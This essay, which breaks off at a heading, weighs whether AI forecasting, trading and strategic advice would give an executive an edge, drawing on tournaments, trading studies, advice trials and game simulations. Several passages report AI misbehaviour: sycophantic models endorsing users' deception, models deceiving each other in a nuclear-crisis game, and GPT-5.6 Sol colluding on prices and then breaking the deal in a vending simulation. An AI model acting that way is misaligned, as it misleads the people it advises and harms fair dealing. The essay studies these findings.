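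The platform's head-to-head score compares two forecasters on the same question. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave. Suppose a team of bots gives an event a 60% chance, a team of people gives it 70%, and it happens. The bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. A score of zero means the two did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the people did.

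### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has repeatedly compared the ten best bots in its tournaments with ten professional forecasters chosen for their record on the platform. Each bot consists of one or more language models inside software that looks up news and submits forecasts.

| Contest | Bots' average head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
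| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus saw no clear sign that bots were catching up with professional forecasters. Less than a year later, they nearly had: *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 1.25 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, reported an even smaller gap. If the two teams had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. The data would also fit a lead of several points for either side, so they don't prove a tie.

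The spring contest was reasonably fair. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots couldn't see. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so the comparison on the 99 shared questions wasn't skewed by picking bots that had been lucky on them. Questions in the wider tournament included whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1 (it was). Executives at either company, or at a competitor, would have found accurate forecasts on these questions useful.

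The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the average was close to even because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals also looked stronger individually than the team result suggests. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

Combining bots improved their forecasts, but only up to a point. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An insider therefore can't get a better forecast just by adding more AI opinions, though this doesn't show that running a good model more often would make the forecast worse, because most of the additional bots were weaker.

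The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal competition open to people and bots. Astral Codex Ten reported that in the spring Cup two people finished ahead of the best AI, which came from the forecasting company Preseen. An AI won for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AI also took second place, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

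This result is slightly at odds with four professionals beating every bot over the same summer, but a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who finishes first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. He has been working with Preseen, so he has no obvious motive to play them down. Both summer results are what we would expect if the best people and the best bots were about equally good.

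### A tie with superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. Dataset questions suit AI well because a model can quickly look up how often a number has risen or fallen, while market questions usually require more judgment.

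In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute called this parity rather than superiority because the difference was well within the range of chance.

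Cassi's system searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It ranked above entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Building frontier models evidently didn't guarantee those companies the best forecasts, though they weren't required to enter their strongest systems. No public contest has measured how well an unreleased model forecasts when its owner wants to keep the result private.

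The human baseline dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty, but it concedes that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. De Neufville says the best forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so superforecasters in 2026 may well be better than they were in 2024.

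The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, argues that another one-off round would also go out of date, because AI would keep improving while the human forecasts stayed fixed. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, also reports that in its work for clients AI hasn't equaled superforecasters, though it admits that the sample is small.

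### Did anyone beat the market?

For its market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the source market's price. If that price implies a 36% chance, an entrant can do respectably by answering 36%. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, therefore asked how many entrants did better than the market.

Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. With so many entries tested, a few will look skilled by luck. After a correction for this, none demonstrably beat the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

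The main test was slightly harder than it sounds because it compared forecasts with the price on the day they were due, while the price that entrants saw was ten days old by then. The newer price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. Some entrants could have looked up the newer price, so it isn't an unfair standard, but a forecaster who fell short of it may still have added something to the older price.

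Cassi and the superforecasters also deserve more credit than the overall result suggests. Other people had publicly singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them separately, without the correction. Both beat the market in those tests, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. There is decent evidence that the very best forecasters, human or AI, can improve on a market price, but no such evidence for most of the AI systems.

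ForecastBench's own simple models forecast much better when given the market price. Dominus measured their performance on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models typically scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by just copying the price. These models lacked the tools and elaborate software of the leading entries, so the best systems may depend on prices much less. Many leading entries' forecasts are very close to market prices, but Dominus cautions that this doesn't prove copying.

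Good Judgment worries that an AI tied to market prices will repeat the market's mistakes. It describes superforecasters who barely changed their forecasts about the Federal Reserve because the Fed had signaled nothing. Those forecasts turned out to be right.

The more serious difficulty for an insider is that many of her questions have no market. Traders bet on the next interest-rate decision, but not on whether two particular directors will change their minds, so in a boardroom fight the AI would have to forecast without a market price to draw on. Where a market does exist, her rivals can see the price for free, so her forecasts give her an advantage only if they are more accurate than the price.

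### What a strategist still needs to know

Even if AI only matches the best human forecasters, it makes good forecasts much easier to get. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. An insider could therefore ask for forecasts every day, on matters too minor to justify hiring anyone. But tournaments test only some of the questions an insider would want to ask, and Alexander thinks researchers now need to learn how quickly AI's performance declines as questions become less conventional.

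One such question is what will happen if the chief executive acts. Suppose a model gives her restructuring a 60% chance of passing if she keeps a disputed clause and 40% if she drops it. Dropping the clause might still help. Executives tend to make concessions when they are already losing, so the lower figure may reflect that tendency rather than the effect of the concession. She needs to know how the same board would respond to each version. She will also choose only one version, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. Randomized experiments like the one with Brazilian mayors avoid this problem, but they require many participants, and she has only one board.

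Individuals are easier to predict when they are public figures. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's agent followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Ministers and heads of regulators also make speeches and announcements that an agent can follow, so AI's tournament record is fairly relevant to an insider dealing with a government. It is less relevant to an insider trying to predict a director who has written little and has never had to vote on whether to keep her chief executive. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. There is little history to analyze for such a director, and the digital twins tested so far are poor substitutes for it.

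Forecasts of rare events are hard to test in any tournament. If 99 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 37% chance that none of them happened. A forecaster who had said 0.1% every time would then score better than one who had correctly said 1%. Telling the two apart reliably would take many more questions. Yet a 1% chance that a plan leads to a criminal investigation could be a good reason to abandon it. Forecasts of slow-moving events are also hard to test. The spring questions resolved within a few months, so they provide little evidence of whether AI could foresee the results of a five-year strategy.

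Finally, tournament organizers choose the questions and write careful rules for deciding the answers, which is a large part of the work in real strategy. The chief executive might get excellent forecasts of how each director will vote but never think to ask whether a major shareholder is about to sue. An AI adviser could suggest that question, and Cassi's system already generates smaller questions to help answer the ones it receives. But tournaments don't score forecasters on whether they notice that the wrong questions are being asked.

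## What is a small forecasting edge worth in a contest?

Even if AI in general only matches the best human forecasters, an insider's private model might still forecast slightly better than whatever her opponents use. The value of that lead depends heavily on the kind of contest, and theory gives a rough estimate of it.

### When does better information help?

Someone who makes a decision alone can't lose by having better information, because she can always ignore it. In *Comparison of Experiments*, David Blackwell (1951) used an exact version of this idea, in which one source of information is more informative than another if a person using it can do at least as well in every possible decision problem. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) proved in general that this holds exactly when the worse source is a noisy copy of the better one. So if someone could produce the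 public model's forecasts by randomly blurring the private model's, the private model is at least as useful in every decision problem.

Few pairs of models would meet that standard. A private model could have a better average Brier score than a public one and still be worse at predicting lawsuits, in which case a chief executive worried about a lawsuit would be better off using the public one. Blackwell's result also assumes that she knows how reliable her information is, and a forecast she trusts too much can hurt her.

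Better information is also worthless if it wouldn't change what she does. Suppose the chief executive values winning a board vote at +100, losing it at −50 and calling it off at 0. She should hold the vote if her chance of winning is above one in three. A better forecast that raises her estimate from 60% to 70% doesn't change her decision. One that lowers it from 40% to 30% leads her to call off the vote, which avoids an expected loss of 5. That gain is small compared with the stakes, as it usually will be, because a slight correction changes a decision only when the options were nearly equally good to begin with.

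In a contest, other people may react to what a player knows. But if there are only two sides and one side's gain is always the other's loss, better information can't hurt her. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) proves this for a broad class of such games. Roughly, she can ignore the new information and still guarantee any result she could guarantee before.

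A boardroom fight is rarely that simple, since the chief executive and a hostile director would both lose if the company collapsed. When interests partly overlap, information can hurt the people who have it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example from Bassan and colleagues. Two players guess in turn whether a card is red or black, and the second hears the first one's guess. If they guess the same color, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite color, and each can expect $3 on average. When both have seen it, they both name the right color and each get only $2.

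In a variation of the game, the first player peeks at the card, which helps him only if he keeps it secret. If the second player doesn't know, she still names the opposite color, and he wins $6 every time. If she does know, she copies him and he gets $2, less than he could have expected without peeking. An insider has a similar problem if her excellent forecasts are common knowledge. When she suddenly brings a vote forward, her opponents can infer that delay would help them.

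Opponents can also exploit the chief executive's knowledge of their plans. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) note in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that in games where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first move hurts the second player. A director who knows that the chief executive can predict her vote might gain by publicly committing to vote no, because the chief executive would then have to offer a concession or give up.

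Information can also be very profitable without benefiting anybody else. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined identical people who trade claims on next year's corn. Each will have 200 units if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. Someone who secretly learns that conditions will be good can sell his claims on bad-year corn, which he knows are worthless, and buy more claims on good-year corn. He ends up with 333 units instead of 200, at the expense of the people he traded with. If everyone had learned the news at once, prices would have adjusted and everyone would still have had 200 units.

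Hirshleifer called this kind of information foreknowledge, because events would eventually reveal it to everybody. Public foreknowledge has social value when people can still change what they produce, but private foreknowledge may have none even then. In another version of the example, the informed person keeps investing in bad-year corn because he can sell it in advance to people who don't know better. Similarly, an AI executive who foresaw a ban on one of her products could sell that business to a less informed company. She would profit, but the buyer would bear the loss and the public would gain nothing.

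### A small edge, repeated

Repetition can make even a tiny edge valuable. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler with a private wire that brings him results before they become public, though with some errors. Suppose the odds are even and the wire is right 52% of the time. Betting everything each time would give him the highest average winnings, but his chance of surviving ten bets without going broke would be about 1 in 700.

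Kelly proposed maximizing the long-run growth of the gambler's money instead. At even odds, someone who is right with probability q should bet a fraction 2q − 1 of his wealth, which in this case is 4%. The expected growth in the natural logarithm of his wealth is then:

0.52 × ln(1.04) + 0.48 × ln(0.96) ≈ 0.0008 per bet

One bet therefore yields almost nothing. Over 1,000 bets the expected growth adds up to 0.8, so he will typically multiply his money by e^0.8, or about 2.2. He still has about a 27% chance of making no profit.

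Small advantages can add up in politics, though political victories don't compound as neatly as money. If one side has a 52% chance of winning each of 101 equally important, independent decisions, it has about a 66% chance of winning most of them.

| Number of bets or decisions | Gambler's gain at the expected growth rate | Chance of winning most of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 52% |
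| 9 | 0.7% | 55% |
| 101 | 8% | 66% |
| 1,001 | 123% | 90% |

The last column is correct only if the decisions are independent. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the chance of winning most of 101 decisions falls from 66% to about 55%, because one scandal or mistaken assumption can lose many of them at once.

The gambler's growth rate rises faster than his edge. It is four times as high at a 54% hit rate as at 52%, and about 25 times as high at 60%. But if he overestimates his hit rate as 54% when it is really 52%, he will bet 8% of his wealth each time, and his expected growth will disappear.

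Kelly's rule applies only if the gambler can reinvest his profits and vary his bets. Kelly also considered a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This man should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the best average return. With a 52% hit rate at even odds, he would make about $40 in 1,000 weeks.

### Have AI traders made money?

Prediction markets nearly meet Kelly's conditions. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest exchanges, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A trader can make many bets, vary their size, and reinvest the profits.

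The most striking reports of AI's success in prediction markets come from company founders. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A small edge could produce that return with enough bets. At even odds and a 52% hit rate, it would take about 13,700 bets sized by the Kelly criterion, or 64 a day. At a 60% hit rate, it would take about 540 bets in total.

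The founder said he could not multiply his money as much again because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him. The blog also says that a trader can put only a few thousand dollars into a typical mispriced contract before the price corrects. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. The blog's author believed both accounts but thought the stock market result could be luck. Both companies sell forecasting, and founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it.

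*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% of their money. On Polymarket, where the models could search the whole exchange for opportunities, they lost an average of only 1.1% in a month, though one of them never traded. The models could search the web but had little other help, and doing more research didn't improve their results. Because they all traded over the same few weeks, the six losses are weaker evidence than six independent experiments would be.

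Newer models and improved betting rules produced higher returns. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) used 94,453 forecasts from 18 models to simulate trades on both exchanges. When bets were larger on contracts where a model disagreed more with the market, Claude Fable 5 earned 29% on the money it bet, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 27%. Most models still lost money, and the simulation assumed that their bets would not move prices.

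Gu and colleagues then had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi for 26 days, starting with $200. It finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%, or 24% without its three best and three worst trades. The result is encouraging, but a month of trading with $200 can't establish a lasting edge. The researchers meant it as a check that their method could work despite fees and thin trading.

They also explain how a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. Suppose the market gives three candidates chances of 80%, 10% and 10%, a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly closer on a Brier-type score. If she divides her money in proportion to her own probabilities, as Kelly's rule recommends, she gets back 72 cents per dollar on average. Kelly's rule assumes her forecast is correct, so it can lead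 her to bet heavily on candidates whose chances she has overestimated.

Fees can also consume most of a small edge. According to the instructions for AI traders in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), Kalshi charges 1.75 cents for buying a 50-cent contract immediately. If the contract is worth 52 cents, the fee cuts the buyer's expected profit from 2 cents to 0.25 cents. With that fee, the gambler who would have more than doubled his money in 1,000 bets gains about 1.3%. Posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it costs only 0.44 cents, but the trade may never happen.

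Heavily traded political markets seem particularly hard to beat. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that no poll-based forecasting model would have made money trading against Kalshi on presidential contests. A model seemed to have some advantage on contracts for House of Representatives seats, but these were thinly traded and the sample was small. The models had no advantage on Senate contracts, which attracted forty times as much money. An edge may therefore be easiest to find in markets where there is little money to win.

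Trading profits also depend on how skilled the other traders are. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) reports that most participants compete against professional traders. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis that found more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 US midterm elections. An AI that takes money from casual bettors hasn't shown that it could outsmart a board with good lawyers. The founders' profits also don't show that a private model has an edge, because forecasting companies mostly build their systems on models that anyone can buy.

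Acting on private knowledge can also expose it. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes how people who bet on secret military plans were revealing those secrets to anyone watching. Similarly, Kelly expected mistaken odds to attract extra betting, which would tend to correct them.

### Board fights, elections and laws

An insider trying to influence a board or a government has far fewer opportunities to use a forecasting edge than a trader does. A chief executive may face one serious vote on her position in a decade, and national elections are held every few years. In a single contest, an edge that raises an insider's chance of winning from 50% to 52% will probably make no difference to the result.

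A small edge may still be worth a great deal to her. If control of the company is worth $10 billion to her, raising her chance of winning by two percentage points is worth $200 million on average, a hundred times what the Preseen founder said he had made. She would be sensible to spend heavily on it, even though she would still lose 48% of the time. But unlike the gambler, who can limit each bet to 4% of the money available, she has to risk her whole job.

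She would also struggle to find out whether she had an edge, because a 52% record isn't clearly better than coin-flipping until it covers about 2,400 results. An AI that trades hundreds of contracts a week can collect that many within months, but no one takes part in that many board fights. She could test her private model on public events, but she would learn little about how well it predicts her directors.

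She might try to get more chances by asking for a forecast on every small choice, such as whom to see first and which clause to mention. But all these choices lead to one vote, so if she wins, she can't tell which of them helped. And if the model has misjudged the most influential director, that one error may make most of its advice wrong.

Her opponents can also respond. A trader keeps the profit once a contract has paid out, even if others then copy the strategy. An executive who spends months preparing for a vote gives directors time to compare notes, hire advisers and work out what she expects. Election campaigns are even more public. If one candidate starts advertising heavily in a neglected district, the other can follow within days, even without the forecast that prompted the move.

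Legislation offers more repetition than either. A company that follows hundreds of bills across many states could use forecasts to decide where to send its lobbyists. Each decision would be fairly small, many results would arrive within a year, and a mistake in one state wouldn't necessarily affect another. A small edge could add up, provided the company had enough staff to act on the forecasts. But a single national law could override all the state laws, leaving the company dependent again on one large contest.

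## Does AI give good strategic advice?

Strategic advice helps someone choose among courses of action when other people will respond to the choice. From a forecast, the chief executive might learn that two of her six opponents are wavering. Strategic advice would cover which of the two to approach first, what to offer, and what to do if the others find out.

In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) rank strategic questions by how much causal understanding they require. The easiest are about what will happen if things carry on as they are, and most questions in forecasting tournaments are of this kind. Predicting what a familiar action would achieve is harder, and predicting what an untried one would achieve is harder still. The hardest task is devising a new plan to bring about a result that existing approaches can't. The researchers predict that AI will enter strategy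 where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

Performance in a boardroom fight is very hard to measure because big moves are rare, results can take years, and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Expert ratings of the advice don't solve this problem. In earlier research, a language model's ratings of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 with venture capitalists' ratings, but *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out that both could share the same biases. Researchers can test advice better by giving an adviser to randomly chosen people, or by replaying the same simulated situation many times.

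### Advice to real businesses

The best field evidence comes from an experiment in Kenya that ran from May to November 2023. Researchers gave a random half of 640 small business owners an adviser based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. The other half got an online business training guide. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the average effect on revenue and profit was close to zero. But owners who had been in the top half before the experiment did 15% better with the adviser, while those in the bottom half did nearly 10% worse. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports the gain for the stronger owners only as a possibility.

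Both groups asked similar questions and got similar suggestions, some of them generic and some suited to the particular business. Weaker owners tended to follow the generic ones, such as cutting prices and buying advertising, which often raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked out ideas that fit their business. One car-wash owner, for example, began selling cold sodas to people waiting for their cars. How much the advice helped therefore depended on the owner's ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who runs an AI company can probably judge business advice well, but she may be worse at judging advice on fighting her own board if she has never done it.

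GPT-4 is now several generations old, and most later trials have not measured business results. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues gave 976 managers a strategic problem to solve with no AI, GPT-4o, or a team of AI agents designed for strategy. With AI, more experienced managers produced better plans without becoming overconfident, but highly educated managers became more overconfident and complacent, especially with the specialized agents. Çelebi's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives made predictions about a stock. Those who consulted ChatGPT were more optimistic and less accurate than those who talked to their peers.

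Newer models still give generic advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina put seven common business dilemmas to ChatGPT, Claude and other models (*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, 2026). The models mostly favored fashionable answers, such as standing out from competitors and planning for the long term, whatever the company's circumstances. The recommendations were nearly identical over tens of thousands of requests, even when the researchers supplied more detail, according to IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI*. Such advice is unhelpful and also predictable, so directors who ask a public model what their chief executive should do may get a fair idea of what her own model has told her.

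Better evidence on executives may come from a trial of AI help with acquisition decisions, which the AEA RCT Registry lists as due to end on December 31, 2026. There seems to be no comparable trial with political campaigns. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) examined 12,977 American campaigns and found that detectable AI-made content rose significantly between 2023 and 2025. But a campaign that uses AI to write emails may not use it for strategic decisions, such as where to send the candidate, and the study didn't measure whether AI advice won any votes.

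### Will the adviser just agree with her?

Powerful people have often had trouble getting honest advice from subordinates. AI also tends to flatter its users and endorse what they already think, a fault researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, discussing a personal dispute with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

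Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about things like investing, sharing money and predicting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some talked to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

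The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser mentions things its user has overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, the gap shrank less but didn't grow. The experiments on personal disputes don't contradict this, because they compared a sycophantic AI with one designed not to be sycophantic, so they couldn't show whether people would have done better without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also checked 54 other models and found a similar average level of sycophancy, with no clear trend over time.

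A chief executive fighting for her job is much more invested in her first opinion than these participants were in theirs. She can also have employees post-train her private model to suit her, and they may not want to tell her that it has become too agreeable. She could guard against this by describing the situation to a fresh copy of the model as though she were one of the six opponents and asking how to defeat the plan, so that the model's sycophancy would work against her plan.

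### Contests with an opponent

Games test strategy against people trying to win, which trials with managers rarely do. In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players need allies but don't have to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system trained for the game, played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. That is a very good result against opponents of mixed ability, but it doesn't show that Cicero was better than the best players.

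General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had various models play France in 20 games each against six copies of a small open model. Larger models generally scored higher. The models made errors in 6% to 14% of their orders. In games without communication, OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored a rival model, Kimi-K2. When players could negotiate, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because it had made promises that limited its moves. Since the opponents were all copies of a small model, these results don't show how the models would do against people.

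People beat language models at a simpler political game in late 2025. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, asked more than 200 volunteers and several popular models to divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the election. Every entry played every other entry. People still took all top ten places when the models joined. The winner made 13 to 21 trips to each of five states and 3 to 5 to each of the others, which beats an even split of 11 trips per state by five states to four. Models submitted simple, stereotyped plans more often than people did. The same arithmetic applies to a board of nine, where five votes are a majority and effort spent on a sixth may be wasted.

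Frontier models have also been tested in simulated nuclear crises, though only against each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival states. Against the other two models, Claude won eight games and lost four, GPT-5.2 won six and lost six, and Gemini won four and lost eight. The ranking changed when games had deadlines. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one.

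In the nuclear crisis game, the models often deceived each other, and their predictions were generally good. But they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Advice never to concede could be disastrous for a chief executive whose best move is to drop a disputed clause. A model may advise differently about a board than about a nuclear crisis, and there were no human players for comparison.

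### Running a simulated company

In business simulations, newer models haven't always been better strategists. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on a teaching exercise in which a battery company divides its research budget between a profitable old technology and a promising new one over eight simulated years. They disguised the names so that models couldn't recall published solutions. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students, but leading models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, fell below it. The later models made good profits from the old technology but neglected the new one. The students had an advantage because they were taking a course on this kind of choice.

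heise online's *AI as boss* reports that in an earlier experiment, GPT-4o beat 344 students and bank managers on many measures in a simulated car industry but coped badly with unexpected events.

Models have since improved at running small businesses. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 in Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In a later contest between three models, Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it.

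*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a more demanding test, in which models run a simulated software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. Each of 16 models ran the company three times for up to 500 days, setting prices, buying advertising and negotiating with large customers while a competitor improved its product. Only three models finished any run with more than $1 million.

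| Player | Cash at the end of its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Simple fixed rules, with no language model | $15.8 million | Not reported |

A program that never changed its prices made more than any of the models, though the comparison favors the fixed rules because the researchers tried many versions and reported the best. The scaffold also mattered a great deal. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they worked through their makers' coding tools, possibly because those tools' instructions are meant for software engineering. An insider could therefore gain an edge from a better strategic scaffold without having a better model, though outsiders could build such a scaffold too. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models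 since this test, and their internal models may do much better on it.

### Would a million copies do better?

Even if one copy of a model is only a decent strategist, an insider could run thousands of copies, or even the million that one defender of Kastner's takeover story imagined.

Extra copies would examine more options. If each copy has a 5% chance of thinking of the one clause that would win over a hostile director, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 copies working independently will think of it. They can also read every speech and court filing and watch for news around the clock, which few executives could pay people to do. But someone still has to recognize the right clause among a hundred suggestions, and the weaker business owners in Kenya failed at much the same task with far fewer suggestions.

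Averaging the copies' opinions helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that one copy's estimate of a director's support is typically off by 10 points. If the copies' errors were independent, averaging 100 of them would reduce the error to 1 point. But copies of one model have the same training and usually read the same files. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the typical error of an average of *n* copies is:

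10 × √(0.5 + 0.5/*n*)

The figure is 7.1 points for 100 copies and about the same for a million. The nearly identical business advice suggests that shared errors are a real problem. Dagaev and colleagues also ran a version of the campaign game with equal numbers of entries from models and people, and people still did better.

The copies do sometimes behave differently. In the simulated software company, the same model made millions in one run and went bankrupt in another. Anyone with an accurate simulator could run a hundred copies and keep the best plan, which is roughly how the researchers found their fixed rules. AI became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games under exact rules. The chief executive has no accurate simulator of her board, so she can't tell in advance which copy's plan would work best.

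More thinking also can't supply missing facts. If a director has privately promised her vote to a colleague, a million copies of an AI reading the public record may all miss it. In Payne's crisis games, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as in the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They still made terrible predictions at decisive moments. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

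Copies of an AI also can't speed up other people. However fast the copies think, a director may still want a week to read the proposal and talk to her lawyer. An ally who supports the chief executive because she has kept her word for ten years won't trust a new adviser as much overnight.

Speed matters more in short contests. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 learned to exploit simple programmed opponents much sooner than people did, although people eventually won about as often. Fast copies might therefore help the chief executive most during the board meeting, when she has five minutes to decide whether to accept an opponent's unexpected amendment.

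## Does AI get better terms in negotiations?

A chief executive can accept an unexpected amendment at a board meeting, refuse it or ask for something in return, as with any offer. Researchers can test this kind of decision more easily than most strategic decisions, because they can give each side known payoffs and measure who did better.

### What is there to win?

Suppose an AI company wants to rent a year of computing from a data center operator. Without a deal, the company would pay $110 million for the same computing elsewhere, and the operator would rent its machines to someone else for $90 million. Negotiation scholars call each side's best option without a deal its BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

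Any price between $90 million and $110 million leaves both sides better off than walking away. If they discuss only the price, they divide a fixed sum of $20 million. At $100 million, each gains $10 million, while at $95 million the company gains $15 million and the operator $5 million. Neither knows the other's limit, so each tries to estimate it while hiding its own.

The company and the operator can enlarge the sum they divide by trading across issues. Suppose that paying the whole year's rent in advance would cost the company $5 million but be worth $15 million to the operator, which needs cash to build. With advance payment, the operator would accept as little as $75 million and the company would pay up to $105 million. They would then have $30 million to divide, and at a price of $90 million each would gain $15 million.

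### AI against trained negotiators

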